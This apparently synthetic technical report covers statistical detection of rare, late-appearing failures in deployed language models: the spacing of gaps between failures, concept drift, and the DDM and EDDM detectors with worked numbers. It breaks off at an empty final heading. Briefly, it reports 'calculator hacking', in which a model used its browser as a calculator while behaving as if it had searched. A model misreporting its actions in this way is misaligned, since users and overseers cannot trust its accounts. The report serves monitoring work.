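# Detecting rare, late-appearing failures in deployed AI models: error spacing, drift signals and rare-event monitoring

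## Rare and late failures in the outputs of a deployed model

Operators of AI models in public use monitor the models' outputs, partly to notice when harmful or mistaken ones become more common. For frequent mistakes, they need little more than a running percentage. A mistake that occurs once in tens of thousands of uses is much harder to track, because weeks can pass between occurrences, and three in one week may mean that something has gone wrong or may be a coincidence. Statisticians had long worked on this problem for factories and hospitals before machine-learning researchers added detectors of their own. All of these methods have to account for how rare events are spaced in time.

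### A stream of outputs

For monitoring purposes, a deployed model is a long sequence of outputs. An output is a failure if someone judges it harmful or wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write this judgement as a function that equals 1 if an output shows the behaviour in question (their example is working instructions for making chlorine gas) and 0 otherwise.

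The failure rate p is the share of outputs that fail, and the expected number of failures is p times the number of outputs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this relation to estimate failures in a live service from test results. The estimate depends on what counts as a failure, so the paper repeats the calculation under three definitions: harmful outputs only, harmful outputs plus anything that is not a refusal, and both of these plus gibberish.

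Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the baseline in this report's recurring example, a billion outputs would contain about 10,000 failures, and a test of 1,000 prompts would contain 0.01 failures on average.

At a failure rate of p, the chance of at least one failure in n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 1% for 1,000 prompts and 5% for 5,000. A tester needs about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The "rule of three" for tests against a fixed limit uses the same arithmetic. A clean result on 1,000 prompts is therefore very weak evidence that the fault is absent, because a model with the fault would pass about 99% of the time, compared with 100% for a model without it.

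Tests can miss failures because test prompts may differ from what users type. Jones and colleagues stress that tests would miss failures even if both sets of prompts came from exactly the same distribution, because there are far too few test prompts. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, add that safety training contributes to the difficulty. Many undesirable outputs are common in a freshly trained model, and developers then train the model further until these outputs are rare. Direct sampling then almost certainly gives an estimate of zero, although cases still appear in the large volume of public use.

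Rates this low do occur in practice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic across four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. From the earliest release to the latest, extremist content occurred in 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 of every 100,000 model turns. Some of this variation may be chance. The sample for each of the earlier releases had about 200,000 conversations, with one graded turn per conversation, so a rate of 2.0 means about four cases.

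For the latest release, the sample grew to about 700,000 conversations, which was still too small to reliably detect a failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them. Under these assumptions, the audit could reliably detect only failures with a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 or more. A failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would occur seven times on average in a sample of this size, and would have about a one in six chance of occurring at least ten times.

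### The gaps between failures

Call the number of outputs from one failure to the next a gap. If every output fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, then a gap of exactly k outputs requires k − 1 sound outputs followed by a failure:

P(gap = k) = (1 − p)^(k−1) · p

The gaps between failures follow a geometric distribution. For a failure rate p, the mean gap is 1/p and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, which are nearly equal when p is small. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the mean gap is 100,000 outputs and the standard deviation is 99,999.5. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a chapter on statistical process control (the use of charts to tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation), gives the standard deviation as √(x̄(x̄ + 1)), where x̄ is the average gap. The added 1 is negligible for gaps this large.

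So even a process with a constant failure rate produces uneven gaps. If the mean gap is 100,000 outputs, half of all gaps are shorter than about 69,000, one in ten is shorter than 10,500, and one in ten is longer than 230,000. In a run of ten gaps, the shortest averages 10,000 outputs and the longest about 293,000.

Suppose the failure rate rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 outputs to 1 in 10,000. The mean gap between failures drops to 10,000 outputs. But before the rise, the shortest gap in a run of ten also averaged 10,000 outputs, so one short gap can hardly show whether the rate has changed.

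The geometric distribution is also memoryless. After 300,000 outputs without a failure, the expected wait for the next one is still 100,000 outputs. Neither a long run without failures nor two failures close together makes another failure more likely.

Counting failures per day or per week works poorly when failures are rare. The hospital data in *SPC Charts for Rare Events* cover 2,193 births, 16 of them with signs that the baby had lacked oxygen. More than half of the fortnightly counts were zero, so the median was also zero, and the usual check for runs above or below the median did not work. Similarly, a service with 20,000 outputs a day and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would record no failures on 82% of days. Longer counting periods remove the zeros, but any change then takes longer to detect.

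Prompts differ in how likely they are to cause a failure, which violates the assumption of equal probabilities. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability of eliciting the behaviour, and most of the risk often sits in the few queries where it is highest. However, as long as inputs arrive independently from an unchanging mix, the stream of failures behaves exactly as if every output failed with the average probability. Clustering is a more serious problem because it violates the assumption of independence. A 2025 fault in Anthropic's software sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Such failures come in bursts, and a detector that assumes independence will mistake some bursts for a change in rate.

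### Three reasons why a failure appears late

A failure first reported months after release may have been occurring at the same rate from the start. The service had to produce enough outputs for a case to occur and for someone to notice it. If a failure occurs once in 10 million outputs and the service produces 100,000 outputs a day, the first case takes 100 days on average. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulations would probably miss a failure this rare. One million simulated conversations have about a 10% chance of containing even one case.

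In other cases the inputs have changed. Many failures depend on a trigger, a feature of the input such as its language or topic. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 has the trigger and the model fails on 1 in 100 of those, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the trigger becomes ten times as common, the rate rises to 1 in 10,000, even though the model responds to each input as it did before.

The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines concept drift, a term from research on data streams, as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers y. The change may be in P(X), the mix of inputs, in P(y|X), the relation between an input and its correct answer, or in both. For example, an election can change P(y|X) by changing the correct answer to a question about who holds an office, and a model that keeps giving the old answer will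 then be wrong. The survey notes that a change in P(X) alone is also called "virtual" drift, because the boundary between correct answers does not move. That name is misleading for anyone counting failures, since failures can increase simply because the inputs that trigger them become more common. Drift can also be sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring, and a failure rate that rises slowly over months is harder to detect than one that jumps overnight.

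Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new third-party tools, privacy updates and the seasons among the things that shift a chatbot's inputs. Their weekly figures suggest that the effect can be large. At the median, misbehaviour rates varied more within the life of one release than between one release and the next. But OpenAI also changed system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) during the life of a release, so shifting inputs may not explain all of the variation.

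The remaining possibility is that the model or the software that serves it has changed. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking, and found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns under GPT-5.2 and 35.2 under GPT-5.4.

Serving software can do the same without a new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the routing fault, which began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, and in the worst hour of 31 August 16% of requests were misrouted. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not detect the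 problem. A fault at 0.8% is 800 times as common as one at 1 in 100,000, but a somewhat worse answer is harder to recognise as a failure than a plainly harmful one. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform, the same fault affected fewer than 4 requests in a million.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a similar episode in the company's coding tool. Three separate product changes had lowered quality, and Anthropic reversed or fixed them after 34, 15 and 4 days. One was a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

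The age of a fault does not determine which explanation applies. In the 2025 case, a workaround from December 2024 hid a compiler bug until engineers removed the workaround in late August. Only then did the bug begin to spoil outputs, so the failure rate changed in August even though the fault was older.

Most detectors in this field look for a change in rate. Shifting inputs and altered software can cause such a change. A failure that has occurred at a steady rate of 1 in 10 million since launch involves no change, so a detector that doesn't flag it is working correctly. Deciding whether that rate is tolerable requires comparing it with a fixed limit. The first reported case looks the same whether the failure is new or has been present since launch. An operator who has kept old outputs can search them for earlier cases, but at such low rates, finding none is only weak evidence that the failure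 is new.

### False alarms and detection lag

A false alarm is a signal a detector raises when the failure rate has not changed. The detection lag is the number of outputs, or the time, from the start of a change to the signal. Statisticians measure both with the average run length, which is the mean number of outputs before a signal. It should be long while the failure rate is unchanged and short after a change. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines the false-alarm rate as 1 divided by the average run length without a change. The usual aim, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), is to minimize the lag while keeping that run length above a chosen minimum.

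A lower alarm threshold lets a detector react to a change sooner but makes false alarms more likely. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of random numbers whose mean rises slightly at observation 500. With the threshold at 2, their detector signals 60 observations after the rise. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make it react sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112.

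Suppose the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 outputs to 1 in 10,000, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 100 baseline failures, or one per 10 million outputs. A service with 100,000 outputs a day would have one failure a day before the rise, ten a day after it, and a false alarm about every 100 days. This example also assumes that someone recognises every failure at once, which is optimistic.

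A very crude detector can quantify the trade-off. It signals whenever a single gap between failures is at or below a fixed length. The average wait for a signal is the mean gap divided by the probability that a gap is that short. The lags below apply to a rise in the failure rate that begins just after a failure.

| Longest gap that triggers a signal | Outputs per false alarm, at 1 in 100,000 | Average lag after the rise to 1 in 10,000 |
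|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs | 10 million | 105,000 outputs (10.5 failures) |
| 3,000 outputs | 3.4 million | 39,000 outputs (3.9 failures) |
| 10,000 outputs | 1.05 million | 16,000 outputs (1.6 failures) |

Only the strictest setting stays within the budget. By the time it signals, ten or eleven failures have occurred, where the old rate would have produced about one.

Much of that lag comes from judging each gap alone. A detector that adds up evidence over many outputs does better, up to a limit. According to a theorem that Xie and colleagues cite, when false alarms are very rare, the shortest achievable lag grows as the logarithm of the average run length divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence each output carries about the change. Here the divergence is about 0.00014 per output, so each further tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 16,400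 outputs, or 1.6 failures, to the best possible detector's lag. In the table, going from the loosest setting to the strictest cuts false alarms by roughly the same factor but adds about 89,000 outputs.

A monitor with an average run length of 10 million outputs can raise a false alarm much sooner. Under the single-gap rule, false alarms are close to memoryless, so half of them arrive within about 7 million outputs of the start and nearly one in ten within the first million. The false-alarm budget also applies to each monitor separately. If an operator gave each of the 20 categories in the OpenAI study its own monitor with the same budget, there would be a false alarm about every 500,000 outputs, or every five days at 100,000 outputs a day.

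## How error-rate and error-spacing detectors raise a warning and a drift signal

Unlike the single-gap rule, two detectors from research on data streams combine evidence from many outputs by keeping a running average over everything since their last reset. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) averages the errors, and the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) averages the gaps between them. Both were designed for classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that keep learning from each new example, so some of their features look odd on a language model whose weights stay fixed after release.

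### DDM and the running error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, assume that examples arrive one at a time. The model predicts a label, the correct label then becomes known, and the detector records either an error or a correct answer. After i examples it holds two numbers. One is p_i, the share of examples so far that were errors. The other is the standard deviation of that share:

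s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

This second number measures how far an error rate based on i examples is likely to be off by chance, and it shrinks as i grows. DDM also remembers the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min. After every example it checks two conditions:

- warning level: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
- drift level: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

Suppose a model has made 100 errors in 1,000 examples and p + s has just reached its lowest value. Then p is 0.100 and s is 0.0095, which puts the warning level at 0.119 and the drift level at about 0.128. If the true error rate now jumps to 30%, the running rate climbs slowly because the average still includes the 1,000 old examples. If errors arrive exactly at their expected pace, DDM reaches the warning level after about 49 more examples and the drift level after about 103, when the running rate is still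 only about 12%.

At the warning level, DDM begins to store examples. At the drift level, it discards the old model and trains a new one on only the stored examples, about 54 in this case. If the sum falls back below the warning level, Gama and colleagues treat the warning as a false alarm and keep the old model. The warning level mainly serves to estimate where the new data begin, so that the replacement model learns as little as possible from the old data.

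*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that the number of examples between the warning and the drift signal measures how fast the change is. The Python library Menelaus, which includes both detectors, reports the positions of the two signals as a recommended retraining window. If no warning precedes the drift signal, the window contains only one example, and the documentation advises caution because the change was abrupt.

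The stored window of 54 outputs is too small to retrain a large language model, but the operator can search it for what the recent failures have in common. After a drift signal, DDM clears its minimum on the assumption that a new model has taken over. If the operator lets the detector reset without fixing the fault, the higher failure rate becomes the new baseline and the detector stops signalling.

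Gama and colleagues describe the two levels as 95% and 99% confidence levels, but these are not equivalent to false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%. An s appears on both sides of each condition, so shortly after the minimum, p has to rise by only about one s_min for a warning and two for a drift signal. DDM also repeats the check at every example, always against the lowest value so far, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Neither level corresponds to a chosen average run length, which an operator with a limit on false alarms needs to set.

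The method also relies on a result from learning theory that a learner's error rate should fall as it sees more examples, provided the data keep the same distribution. A significant rise therefore suggests that the distribution has changed. A fixed language model doesn't learn from its outputs, so its error rate p stays roughly level, and p + s declines only because s shrinks. The test can still work, but a rise stands out less without a downward trend in p.

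### The 2004 experiments

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets. Each dataset has two classes in equal numbers and is divided into several "contexts" of 1,000 examples, each with a different labelling rule. In most of the datasets, the positive and negative labels swap when the context changes. In STAGGER, the examples are shapes with a size and a colour, and the rule changes from "small and red" to "green or circular" and then to "medium or large". In CIRCLES, the only dataset that the paper describes as gradual, positive and negative examples lie on either side of a circle that moves and grows.

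The researchers trained three kinds of model with and without DDM and compared the error rates of the final models. The last row shows averages over all eight datasets.

| Dataset | Perceptron, without → with DDM | Neural network, without → with DDM | Decision tree, without → with DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | 0.048 → 0.029 | 0.351 → 0.002 | 0.265 → 0.016 |
| SINE1 (labels swap) | 0.126 → 0.115 | 0.489 → 0.019 | 0.490 → 0.081 |
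| MIXED (labels swap) | 0.100 → 0.111 | 0.240 → 0.065 | 0.491 → 0.465 |
| GAUSS (labels swap, noisy) | 0.384 → 0.386 | 0.395 → 0.150 | 0.380 → 0.144 |
| CIRCLES (gradual) | 0.410 → 0.413 | 0.233 → 0.225 | 0.205 → 0.109 |
| Average of all eight | 0.222 → 0.217 | 0.395 → 0.088 | 0.410 → 0.136 |

The neural network and the decision tree gained a lot from DDM, which is unsurprising for datasets where the labels swap. A model that learns from both contexts at once sees each kind of example with both labels and can do little better than guess, hence the error rates near 0.49. Discarding the old half of the data removes the conflicting labels. The perceptron, a simple linear model, gained almost nothing and did slightly worse on three datasets. Its error on SINE1 was low even without DDM, so it may have been adapting to the changes by itself.

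A label swap is about the easiest change to detect, because a model that was right 95% of the time is suddenly wrong 95% of the time. A few dozen examples give DDM ample evidence. On CIRCLES, where the drift is gradual, the neural network's error barely changed.

The paper also uses real data, 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market between May 1996 and December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. On the last day of data, a decision tree with DDM had an error rate of 0.104, compared with 0.187 for a tree trained on all the data and 0.125 for one trained on the last year. Gama and colleagues also used the test answers to pick the best of more than a hundred possible training periods, which also gave 0.104. They call this an excellent indicator of the method's performance, but a day has only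 48 records, so 0.104 means 5 errors and 0.125 means 6. The last week's results are more reliable because they cover 336 records. The error rate that week was 0.199 with DDM, 0.235 with all the data and 0.190 with the best training period.

Nobody knows whether or when the electricity data changed, so this test cannot measure detection lag. The evidence on false alarms is a single run on census data. Those data come from one point in time, so they should contain no drift, and DDM never signalled. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give an estimate of how often DDM raises false alarms.

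### EDDM and the average gap

Manuel Baena-García and colleagues presented EDDM at a workshop on data streams in 2006. According to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), they designed it to detect the slow, gradual drifts on which DDM had failed.

EDDM updates its figures only when an error occurs. It keeps the average gap p′ between errors and the standard deviation s′ of those gaps, and it remembers the highest value that p′ + 2s′ has reached. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) interprets this maximum as the moment when the model best fitted the data, since errors were then furthest apart. At each error EDDM calculates a ratio:

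(p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max)

A ratio below 0.95 raises a warning, and a ratio below 0.90 raises a drift signal. As in DDM, the detector stores data from the warning onwards and resets after a drift signal. The documentation for *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, part of the Python data-stream library scikit-multiflow, gives the same formula and thresholds. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021) describes 0.95 and 0.90 as empirical recommendations, so they come from practice and have no associated error probability.

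Menelaus describes the sum p′ + 2s′ as an approximation to the 95th percentile of the gaps. The approximation is almost exact for the geometric gaps between rare failures. Their standard deviation nearly equals their mean, so the sum is about three mean gaps, and about 5% of gaps are longer than that. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the sum would settle near 300,000 outputs. EDDM therefore signals drift when its estimate of the 95th percentile has fallen by a tenth from its peak.

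EDDM also waits for 30 errors before it signals anything, whereas DDM waits for only 30 examples. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM* explains that DDM has this minimum because one example weighs too heavily in the average at the start. EDDM's wait is much longer when errors are rare, since 30 errors at a rate of 1 in 100,000 take 3 million outputs on average.

The ratio also falls when a trigger becomes more common, so the claim in *From XAI to MLOps* that EDDM cannot detect virtual drift is too strong. EDDM misses only shifts in the inputs that do not affect the errors.

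### A stream worked by hand

In an invented example, the gaps between errors alternate between 20 and 180 outputs, so the average gap p′ is 100 and the standard deviation s′ is 80. Real gaps are less regular, but their spread is similar. After 30 errors, at output 3,000, p′ + 2s′ is 100 + 160 = 260, which is also its maximum so far.

Now the error rate doubles, and the gaps become 10 and 90 outputs. The detector averages these new gaps with the 30 old ones. At the 32nd error, the gaps add up to 3,100 outputs, so the average is 3,100/32 = 96.9. The standard deviation is 79.0, and the average plus two standard deviations is 254.9.

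| Errors so far | Output number | Average gap p′ | Standard deviation s′ | p′ + 2s′ | Ratio to the maximum | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 260.0 | 1.000 | |
| 32 | 3,100 | 96.9 | 79.0 | 254.9 | 0.981 | |
| 34 | 3,200 | 94.1 | 78.1 | 250.3 | 0.963 | |
| 36 | 3,300 | 91.7 | 77.1 | 245.9 | 0.946 | warning |
| 40 | 3,500 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 238.1 | 0.916 | warning |
| 42 | 3,600 | 85.7 | 74.4 | 234.6 | 0.902 | warning |
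| 43 | 3,610 | 84.0 | 74.4 | 232.8 | 0.895 | drift |

The detector raises the warning at the 6th error after the rate doubles and the drift signal at the 13th, 610 outputs after the doubling. By then it has stored about 310 outputs. Its average gap is still 84, although the true average has been 50 since output 3,000. The standard deviation changes even more slowly because the old gaps of 180 outputs keep it high.

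This calculation follows the formula, and so does *R/EDDM.R*, a port of the scikit-multiflow version to the statistical language R. The R code withholds signals until there have been more than 30 errors, but it starts recording the maximum from about the 30th output. When errors are rare, the first gap is already longer than 30 outputs, so a long first gap can set a maximum that later gaps will not match, even if the error rate stays the same. Menelaus records the maximum only from the 30th error, and its programmers note in a code comment that updating it sooner "seems like a bad idea".

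The version of the Menelaus code shown in its documentation has a more serious problem. To update a standard deviation, a program should keep a running sum of squared differences and take the square root of the average each time. Menelaus overwrites the sum with this square root, so nearly all of the earlier spread is lost at the next error. In the stream above, its s′ after 30 errors would be about 15 instead of 80. At the second error after the change, a gap of 90 happens to be close to the average, so s′ falls to about 1.4 and the code signals drift with a ratio of 0.77. Any ordinary gap close to the average can have the same effect when nothing has changed, so on a stable stream with uneven gaps this code would usually raise a false alarm within a few errors of the 30th. Its DDM code makes the same mistake, and also multiplies the current s by 2 and 3 where the published rule uses s_min.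 An operator who takes a detector from a library would do well to test it first on simulated failures at a constant rate.

### Whether gaps give earlier notice

The usual argument for EDDM is that the spacing between errors changes before the error rate does. According to *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026), tracking these distances makes the method more sensitive to errors that gradually become more frequent, even before the total number of errors has jumped.

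This explanation is weak because the average gap contains the same information as the running error rate, so it cannot reveal a change any earlier. At the moment of an error, all the gaps so far add up to the number of outputs so far. The average gap is therefore the number of outputs divided by the number of errors, which is exactly 1 divided by the running error rate. In the worked stream, 43 errors in 3,610 outputs give an average gap of 84.0 and an error rate of 1.19%. The standard deviation adds some information, but when old and new gaps are mixed, it tends to keep the sum high and delay the signal.

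EDDM and DDM differ mainly in their thresholds. EDDM requires a fixed proportional change. If the spread shrinks in step with the average, a ratio of 0.90 means the running error rate has risen by about 11%. DDM requires a rise of about two standard deviations, a margin that narrows as the history grows. When errors are uncommon, this margin is roughly 2/√E of the error rate, where E is the number of errors so far, which gives 20% after 100 errors and 6% after 1,000. EDDM's threshold is more sensitive until around 320 errors, when the two are equal, and DDM's is more sensitive after that.

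The next table compares them for a model with an initial error rate of 10%. The figures are rounded and assume that every average equals its expected value, so they leave out random variation.

| Change in the error rate | Outputs before the change | Outputs from the change to DDM's drift signal | Outputs from the change to EDDM's drift signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump from 10% to 30% | 1,000 | 100 | 110 |
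| Jump from 10% to 30% | 10,000 | 310 | 1,100 |
| Climb of one percentage point per 1,000 outputs | 1,000 | 4,800 | 3,000 |
| Climb of one percentage point per 1,000 outputs | 10,000 | 4,300 | 6,500 |

With 1,000 outputs of history, EDDM signals gradual change earlier than DDM, at an error rate of 13% compared with almost 15%. Contexts in the 2004 experiments were 1,000 examples long, so EDDM should look like an improvement on similar streams. After 10,000 stable outputs, however, DDM signals both kinds of change well before EDDM. A deployed model with a long quiet record is closer to this second situation, provided it has had enough errors.

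Random variation makes EDDM faster to detect changes but less reliable. The stored maximum is the highest of many noisy values, so the ratio is usually somewhat below 1 before anything has changed. A smaller further drop, whether from a real change or from noise, is then enough to trigger a signal. False alarms are especially likely when there have been few errors.

Both detectors average over the whole history since the last reset, so the longer a model has performed well, the more new evidence it takes to shift the average. A CUSUM chart instead limits how much earlier good performance can offset later failures. In the table, ten times as much history makes DDM three times slower to detect a jump and EDDM ten times slower.

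*Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* uses EDDM's ratio as a continuous reading between 0.9 and 1 to control how far a classifier may train on its own predictions as the data change. An operator could also plot this ratio for a deployed model and see it fall before it crosses a fixed level, though plotting it would not make it less noisy.

### A comparison from June 2026

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, tested EDDM against newer methods. Four of these belong to the same family, which borrows from statistical process control. RDDM is a version of DDM that discards old examples, and EWMA is a running average that gives recent errors more weight. FHDDM and FTDD compare recent errors with earlier ones, using different statistical tests. The comparison did not include DDM, so the paper's advice to prefer DDM for sudden changes and EDDM for gradual ones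 of moderate speed does not come from its own results.

Each artificial stream has 40,000 examples and contains three changes, either abrupt or spread over 1,000 examples. Whenever a detector signalled, the classifier retrained on the most recent examples. The score is AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

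EDDM and EWMA tied for the highest average AUC in their family on gradual change, with 0.60 when using a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as examples arrive). The other three detectors had 0.58. All five had 0.55 with naive Bayes, a simpler classifier. FTDD led on abrupt change with 0.69, while EDDM had 0.62.

The lead of 0.02 is small, and the average hides large differences between streams. EDDM scored 0.78 on one of the three gradual streams, but 0.52 and 0.49 on the other two, where the classifiers did about as well as guessing. An adaptive random forest, which keeps many trees and replaces the ones that perform badly, scored 0.97 and 0.96 on those two streams, so they could be learned. Something therefore failed in the cycle of detecting a change and retraining. EDDM may have missed the changes or signalled too late, or it may have signalled on time and the retraining went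 wrong. The AUC scores don't show which, because they measure the classifier at the end of the cycle.

For the same reason, the comparison reports no detection lags or false-alarm rates, although the known positions of the changes in the artificial streams would have allowed both. A false alarm lowers this score only a little if the classifier soon recovers from the unnecessary retraining, but it is a bigger problem for an operator who has to investigate every signal. Khan and Sadaoui warn, citing earlier work, that EDDM is sensitive to noise and prone to false positives. Their artificial streams have no noise, so they could hardly have tested this there.

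All the streams, including the two from real electricity and network data, also have balanced classes. Errors are plentiful under these conditions. A classifier that is close to guessing gets about half the examples wrong, so EDDM would reach the 30 errors it needs after about 60 examples.

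## Why these detectors are slow and noisy when errors are sparse

A language model that fails once in 100,000 outputs takes far longer than a benchmark classifier to produce the 30 errors that EDDM needs. Even then, the averages that DDM and EDDM keep are too noisy to show a change reliably. Waiting for more errors reduces the noise but makes both detectors slower to respond.

### The wait for thirty errors

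At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a service with 100,000 outputs a day takes about a month, give or take five or six days, to reach 30 errors. People or software have to check all of the roughly 3 million outputs, because a missed failure would merge two gaps between errors into one. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (Yu, Abraham and colleagues, 2017) calls the 30-error wait "impractical" for imbalanced data streams, where one class is much rarer than the other.

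EDDM can still detect a rise in the failure rate that occurs during the wait for the first 30 errors. If the rate rises tenfold just after the tenth error, the next 20 errors take only 200,000 outputs. If every average equals its expected value, EDDM then signals about eight errors after the 30th, or about 280,000 outputs after the rise. If the rate rises before the first error, however, EDDM has no earlier gaps to compare with and takes the higher rate as its baseline.

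EDDM also discards its record after every drift signal, so after a false alarm it must wait for another 30 errors before it can signal again. In the running example, that takes another month.

### Noise larger than the drift margin

EDDM signals drift when p′ + 2s′, the average gap plus two standard deviations, falls 10% below its past maximum. This sum also varies by chance. Let μ be the true mean gap. For rare failures the standard deviation of the gaps is also about μ, and for a record of n gaps:

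- the variance of p′ is μ²/n
- the variance of s′ is about 2μ²/n
- the covariance of p′ and s′ is about μ²/n

The variance of the sum is therefore:

Var(p′ + 2s′) ≈ (1 + 4·2 + 4·1)·μ²/n = 13μ²/n

The sum is about 3μ, so its relative standard error is √13/(3√n), or about 1.2/√n. Most of this noise comes from s′, which depends heavily on the few longest gaps.

After 30 errors, the standard error of EDDM's statistic is 22%, more than twice the 10% drift margin. EDDM needs about 1,300 errors for that margin to equal three standard errors. At one error per 100,000 outputs, collecting that many errors takes 130 million outputs, or more than three and a half years at 100,000 outputs a day.

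The figure of 1,300 is approximate because EDDM compares the sum with its own past maximum, not with the true value. The current sum and the past maximum are calculated from many of the same gaps, so they partly move together. Even so, when the failure rate is constant, the change in the sum between the 30th and 60th errors has a standard deviation of about 16%. Comparing the sum at just those two points would show a fall of 10% or more about one time in four.

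EDDM makes the comparison at every error and always against the highest value so far, which further raises the chance of a false alarm. If the sum rises more than 11% above its true value, returning to that value is a fall of at least 10%, which is enough to trigger a false alarm. A rough calculation suggests this happens in about half of all stable streams. Other streams give a false alarm after a lower peak, when the sum then drops below its true value.

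Most of these false alarms occur within the first hundred or so errors after a reset. If a stream gets through that period without one, the average soon includes so many gaps between errors that neither chance nor a real change moves it much.

### Old gaps hold the average in place

Suppose the failure rate rises tenfold and a share w of the gaps in EDDM's record date from before the rise. With the old mean gap as the unit, the new mean gap is 0.1. The average of the mixture is 0.1 + 0.9w, and its variance is:

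w·1 + (1 − w)·0.01 + 0.81·w(1 − w)

The first two terms are the spread within the old gaps and within the new ones. The last term comes from the distance between the two groups and keeps s′ high after a change. Before the rise, p′ + 2s′ is 3, so the detector signals drift when this sum falls to 2.7. That happens at w ≈ 0.765, when there are about 31% as many new errors as old ones.

By then the average gap has fallen by 21%, but the standard deviation by only 4%. If the standard deviation had shrunk in proportion to the average, new errors equal to 12.5% of the old ones would have been enough. The mixture of long and short gaps therefore makes EDDM about two and a half times slower.

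The next table applies this to a rise in the error rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. It also gives DDM's lag from the same record, assuming DDM has a sound baseline. All lags exclude random variation.

| Failures before the rise | Outputs they take | Standard error of EDDM's sum | EDDM's lag in outputs (failures) | DDM's lag in outputs (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 million | 22% | 92,000 (9) | 120,000 (12) |
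| 100 | 10 million | 12% | 310,000 (31) | 220,000 (22) |
| 300 | 30 million | 7% | 920,000 (92) | 380,000 (38) |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 4% | 3.1 million (307) | 700,000 (70) |

The single-gap rule that stays within the false-alarm budget has a lag of 105,000 outputs. After 1,000 baseline failures, EDDM is about 30 times slower than that rule. EDDM matches the rule's speed only when its record is so short that chance alone can easily trigger a false alarm.

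Changing the settings does not solve the problem. The EDDM code in Menelaus lets the user choose the minimum number of errors and the two thresholds. Lowering the minimum to 10 errors would cut the wait to a million outputs but raise the standard error to 38%. Keeping the minimum at 30 and widening the margin to three standard errors would lower the drift threshold from 0.90 to about 0.34. After 30 baseline failures, a tenfold rise in the failure rate would then take about 280 new failures, or 2.8 million outputs, to trigger a signal.

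### DDM before the first failure

DDM has a different problem with sparse errors. Until the first failure, the running error rate p and its standard deviation s are both zero, so DDM stores p_min = 0 and s_min = 0, and the warning and drift levels are also zero. Under the published rule, p + s only has to be greater than or equal to the threshold, so read literally, the rule is satisfied even without a failure. If a program requires p + s to be strictly greater, it gives no signal until the first failure, when p + s crosses both levels at once.

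DDM waits for 30 examples before it checks for drift, but this wait does not help. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one in 3,300 sets of 30 outputs contains a failure, so the stored minimum is almost always zero when the wait ends.

After the signal, DDM resets and starts again with no failures on record. The next failure triggers it again, as does nearly every later one, so the alarms don't show whether the failure rate has changed. In the standing example, DDM would raise a false alarm about every 100,000 outputs, 100 times as often as the budget allows.

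Requiring a minimum number of errors before testing for drift, as EDDM does, prevents a single failure from triggering an alarm. After 30 failures, one more raises the running error rate by about 3%, well below the roughly 37% rise needed to signal drift. But the detector then has to wait for the same 3 million outputs before it can signal anything.

### False alarms and lag in published tests

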